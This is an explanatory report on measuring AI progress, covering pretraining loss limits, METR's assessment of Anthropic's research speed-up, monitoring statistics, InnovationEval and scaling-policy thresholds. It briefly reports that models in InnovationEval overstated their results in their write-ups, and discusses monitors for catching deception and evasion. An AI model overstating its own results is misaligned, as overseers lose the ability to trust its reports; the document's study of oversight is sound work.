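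According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed an explanation on 5 December for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. The explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they produce while reasoning. For example, better pretraining might add 3 points to an index in a typical year, and better use of long reasoning might add 12. If pretraining adds 10 points the next year and reasoning adds 5, the index again rises by 15, although the contribution of pretraining has more than tripled. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

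### Using loss as a limit

Pachocki wants companies to do more than publish their losses. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies could share a set of "common limits", defined partly by loss. A company that reached one would promise to go no further until it had passed a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. For example, a company might stop at a loss of 0.70 until its monitors could reliably catch a model deceiving its users.

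Loss has an advantage over computing power for this purpose because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, and a limit on computing power would miss that improvement. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning also applies here. Under a limit that stopped pretraining at about 0.90, a company could still have gone from GPT-4o to o3. He adds that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. Lorica notes a further problem in Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and might then make a sudden jump when the limit rose.

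His remaining objection is that a company can change the number by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. If the held-out text is code, a company could stay above the limit by putting less code in the pretraining data and teaching the model to program afterwards. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as something pretraining teams routinely adjust, so a company might do this without intending to cheat.

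It would also be hard to set common limits for all companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so their values are not comparable. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even the slopes need to be compared with care, because a more predictable codebase or a different tokenizer can shrink or enlarge every difference between models. It is safer to compare how fast a company's loss is falling with its own earlier rate than with another company's rate. Mowshowitz accepts this for now and cares most about how each company's own models change over time.

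A shared text would solve part of the problem, but it would have to stay secret from every company that trained on similar material, and someone would have to choose its contents. Kaplan instead favours combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### The unknown floor

Part of any text is unpredictable, like the result of a coin toss. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason a reader could discover. Because of such choices, the average loss can't fall below a certain level, and nobody knows what that level is for OpenAI's code.

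The significance of a given fall in loss depends on where the floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the loss that any model could remove if the floor is 0.6, but about a quarter if it is 0.3. A floor of 0.6 would also mean that loss could keep falling at the recent rate for only about a year before it had to level off, whatever was happening to the models' abilities.

Equal drops in loss, like equal steps on a capability index, also don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 could do many things that GPT-3.5 could not. Another drop of 0.08 in average loss, from 0.76 to 0.68, might bring a larger change if the remaining errors are on tokens that require deep reasoning, or a smaller one if the model mostly gets better at guessing variable names.

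Average loss also hides differences between kinds of text. On a test that is 90% code and 10% policy writing, a model's average loss falls by 0.15 if its loss falls by 0.2 on the code and rises by 0.3 on the policy writing. To address this, *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures models' fit to 546 separate domains.

### Predicting both sides of a dispute

Loss on philosophy or policy writing would be more relevant to contested questions than loss on OpenAI's code. But it would measure how well a model predicts what people write, and people write conflicting answers to these questions.

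Suppose each philosopher in Bourget and Chalmers's survey writes down an answer to Newcomb's problem and a model has to predict it. A model that uses the survey percentages (39% for two boxes, 31% for one and 30% for other responses) has an expected loss of 1.09. A model that gives "one box" a probability of 90% and each of the other two answers 5% has an expected loss of 2.10, even if taking one box is right.

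A sensible model would keep its own answer separate from its prediction of what people will say. It could encode that one-boxing is correct and still predict that 39% of philosophers will choose two boxes. Its loss would then be the same as that of a model that makes the same prediction without encoding which answer is correct, so loss can't distinguish the two.

Context makes the task more demanding. After the words "As a causal decision theorist, I would take", a good predictor assigns high probability to "both", because causal decision theory is the usual basis for taking two boxes. Predicting the rest of the essay requires knowing which arguments its author would find convincing and which objections the author would try to answer. Low loss on such essays would therefore be evidence that a model understands each position, which is also what the Ideological Turing Test measures.

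Information about the truth lowers a model's loss when the truth affects what people write. A model with an accurate estimate of how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminated in a city will better predict the figures in a careful study of that city. A model that could distinguish true conjectures from false ones would better predict the titles of future papers. But no published figure or result shows how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for better pay. Authors' opinions on that question affect the text, but the reasons one opinion is better than another affect it only if authors find them convincing.

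Even where good judgement helps prediction, it would barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on judging a difficult argument correctly, and a new model gives each of those tokens twice the probability the old model did. The average loss falls by ln 2 / 10,000, or about 0.00007. OpenAI's loss has fallen by that much roughly every four hours since February 2026.

Cooper and colleagues collected rated critiques that allow a rough check of pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, which would suggest similar performance. But o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends more computation on each answer, matched the human ratings much more closely than GPT-4o did. The improvement probably came from training after pretraining or from the extra computation, neither of which pretraining loss measures.

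## Evidence from effects on research and work

Another way to measure a model is to look at what changes when people use it. If a company's researchers produce better models sooner with AI than without it, nobody has to decide whether the AI's individual answers were right. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Few outsiders can see that evidence, and the effects depend on more than the model's ability.

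### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, the source of the AECI plot discussed earlier, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure such an effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis.

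In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's records and staff.

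Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'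 models.

Outsiders can therefore examine mostly another trend on a capability index, and the steps on any such index are uneven. The public version omits most of the other evidence that weighed heavily with METR, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic had removed something and whether it mattered to the conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

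The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

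### The measures Anthropic publishes

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that any developer could report: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people and software oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

The first measure uses an automation scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated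 how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may not reflect a sudden change, because the share of tasks above a cut-off can rise quickly when many tasks are just below it. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve and the whole curve moves up at a steady pace. If the share above the cut-off goes from 1% to 26% in six months, it reaches about 85% in the next six. The measure also relies on a model to grade the work of a closely related model, and those grades need checking against people's.

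The share of work that AI leads doesn't by itself determine how fast research goes either. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If working with Claude also doubled the speed of the rest, research would go 2.7 times as fast.

The second measure covers two kinds of monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another examines completed work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. These figures describe only what the monitors catch. Estimating how much they miss would require planting dangerous actions and counting how many got through.

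For the third measure, Anthropic recorded how it used its computing power between 13 and 20 July, including the share that went to safety research. The company warns that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share understates its safety effort. The measure would help outsiders notice if a company moved resources from safety to capabilities, but it reveals little about how good the resulting models are. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such figures.

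### Inventing a training method

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by deciding beforehand what outcome to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) presented early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The test gives a model the problem behind a recent human paper, which the model has not been exposed to, and measures how much of the paper's improvement the model can achieve with its own method. The first paper used in the test introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

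The score is the gain from the model's method divided by the gain from the human method. If the human method raised accuracy from 50% to 70% and the model's method raised it to 53%, the model would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, after running experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a good reason to measure the gain rather than rely on a model's account of it. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but their training had already exposed them to it.

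These results are consistent with METR's. A researcher who has a good idea can use AI to test it in an afternoon, which speeds up research even if the AI would never have had the idea. Kirgis and colleagues' results are consistent with this too, since their agents did the engineering for two papers but drew poor conclusions.

The human result is also a demanding comparison, because researchers publish methods that worked, and most attempts to improve training don't lead to a notable paper. If Epoch AI gave ten human teams the same problem and budget, the typical team might also recover only a fraction of the published gain. A result of 15% against 2% on one problem is a weak basis for ranking the two models, because a single lucky idea could account for the difference. Testing on more problems would help, though each problem stops being a useful test for models trained on the paper that describes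 its solution.

### Code, releases and research

Companies have far more data on programming than on invention. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that the company has accepted and added to its code. The developers met the target, and the share of changes they later reversed did not rise.

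That is evidence of more output, but the number of pull requests was also the target, and a programmer can double it by submitting one change as two pull requests. Reversals are also an imperfect check on quality, because the company reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix.

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang tracked output from code through to releases and downloads. Their May working paper used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store their code, according to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax, *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026). With AI agents, the developers produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, finished versions that people can install. A later account by MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but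 does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), gives increases of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases, with no matching rise in downloads.

The table lists the GitHub results alongside three figures from Anthropic. A reader could choose any of these figures as a measure of how much AI helps programmers, but their baselines differ, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

| Outcome | Multiple of the earlier level |
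|---|---|
| Anthropic: staff's estimate of their own speed | about 12 |
| Anthropic: code merged per day | 8 |
| Anthropic: rate of improvement on the AECI | 1.9 |
| GitHub: lines of code | 8.4 |
| GitHub: releases | 1.2 |

The increase in code is almost the same in both places, but people have drawn very different conclusions from it. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR that some colleagues disagree with, estimated how an eightfold increase in code affects an Anthropic researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose, and every economic model he tried showed output more than doubling.

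A simple version of the calculation shows what the answer depends on. Economists often assume that if one input to production is multiplied by m, output is multiplied by

m^s,

where s is that input's weight. If code has a weight of one third in research, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. If half of the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and research rises by a factor of only 1.6. Anthropic itself cautions that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. On the same formula, 8.4 times as much code would produce 1.2 times as many releases if code had a weight of only about 9%.

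Code may matter more in a laboratory, because a researcher can run an experiment as soon as the program works, whereas a release may have to wait for reviewers, testing and a decision about whether users want it. But the 20% GitHub figure is firmer evidence about the outcome it measures, because it comes from counting releases, while Kwa's factor comes from a model of research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the increase in research labour it implies. The calculation assumes that growth in training compute and better methods each normally contribute half of a company's progress. For progress to double while compute grows at its usual rate, methods must then contribute three times as much as before (1.5 units instead of 0.5). Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.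 If the two matter equally, discoveries grow with the square root of labour, so tripling them takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts the increase at four to nine times. Sustaining the faster pace could by now take about ten times as much labour, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra remarks that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the labour weight. Tripling the discoveries would take nearly 16 times as much labour with a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and about six times as much with a weight of 0.6. The calculation still explains how a researcher could feel ten times as productive at a company whose models improve only twice as fast.

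### Why effects lag behind ability

A change in a firm's output depends on the model's ability and on other things, including how many people use it. If a model makes each user 1.5 times as productive and 20% of a firm's staff use it, the firm's output rises by 10%. If 60% use the same model, output rises by 30%. A price cut that lets staff run more agents could also raise output without any change in the model, as could a better coding tool built around it.

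A new model's effects also take time to appear. A firm may need months to approve the model, connect it to existing software and change how its teams work, and by then the developer may have released a successor. Progress judged by these effects would seem slow at first and then fast, as people learned to use abilities the models already had. Progress can also seem to slow when something else limits output. If reviewers already have more code than they can read, a better programming model may barely increase the number of releases.

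For these reasons, effects on research and work are poor evidence about which of two recent models is better, unless someone randomly assigns the models to similar tasks. They are better evidence that AI as a whole has become useful, and expert disagreement about the answers matters little to that question.

### Checking what staff believe

Staff know their own work well, but they rarely see how long it would have taken without AI. Anthropic's twelvefold figure for October came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. "Four times as productive" could mean finishing the same tasks in a quarter of the time, or doing many extra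 tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

Such impressions can be wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The models were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. However, the programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is still a reason to check people's estimates.

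A company's safety case can rest partly on such surveys. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but did not think the report supported it. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative.

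A better check would be to randomly choose which tasks staff may do with AI, though staff who depend on AI may refuse tasks they have to do without it. A company could also give a new model to some teams a month before others and compare the teams.

### A safety threshold near the estimate

These estimates matter because developers' safety policies typically commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach a named level of capability. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three new models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

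Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of such commitments, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the reason is plausibly automation by AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than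 "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later analyses of the AECI alone produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Kinniment and colleagues warned in the same month that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

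Even with exact data, the wording of the policy's threshold would be open to interpretation. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, read the same policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's twofold acceleration and its guess that 80% was due to AI, and estimated that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's estimate meets the threshold if the policy requires the total rate of progress to double with AI as the main cause, but not if AI alone must double it.

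The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, a twofold acceleration over METR's average would be a 1.67-fold acceleration over the policy's baseline.

Someone at the company therefore has to decide whether stronger safeguards are needed, and the decision depends on how the company treats uncertainty. Anthropic would already need them under a rule that applied as soon as the interval for the AECI (1.5 to 2.8) included 2, but not under one that applied only once the whole interval was above 2. The common limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed would give a more precise number to compare with a threshold, but someone would still have to judge which loss corresponds to a dangerous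 level of ability. A company can at least choose its rule before it knows the estimate and let outside evaluators see the evidence it relies on.
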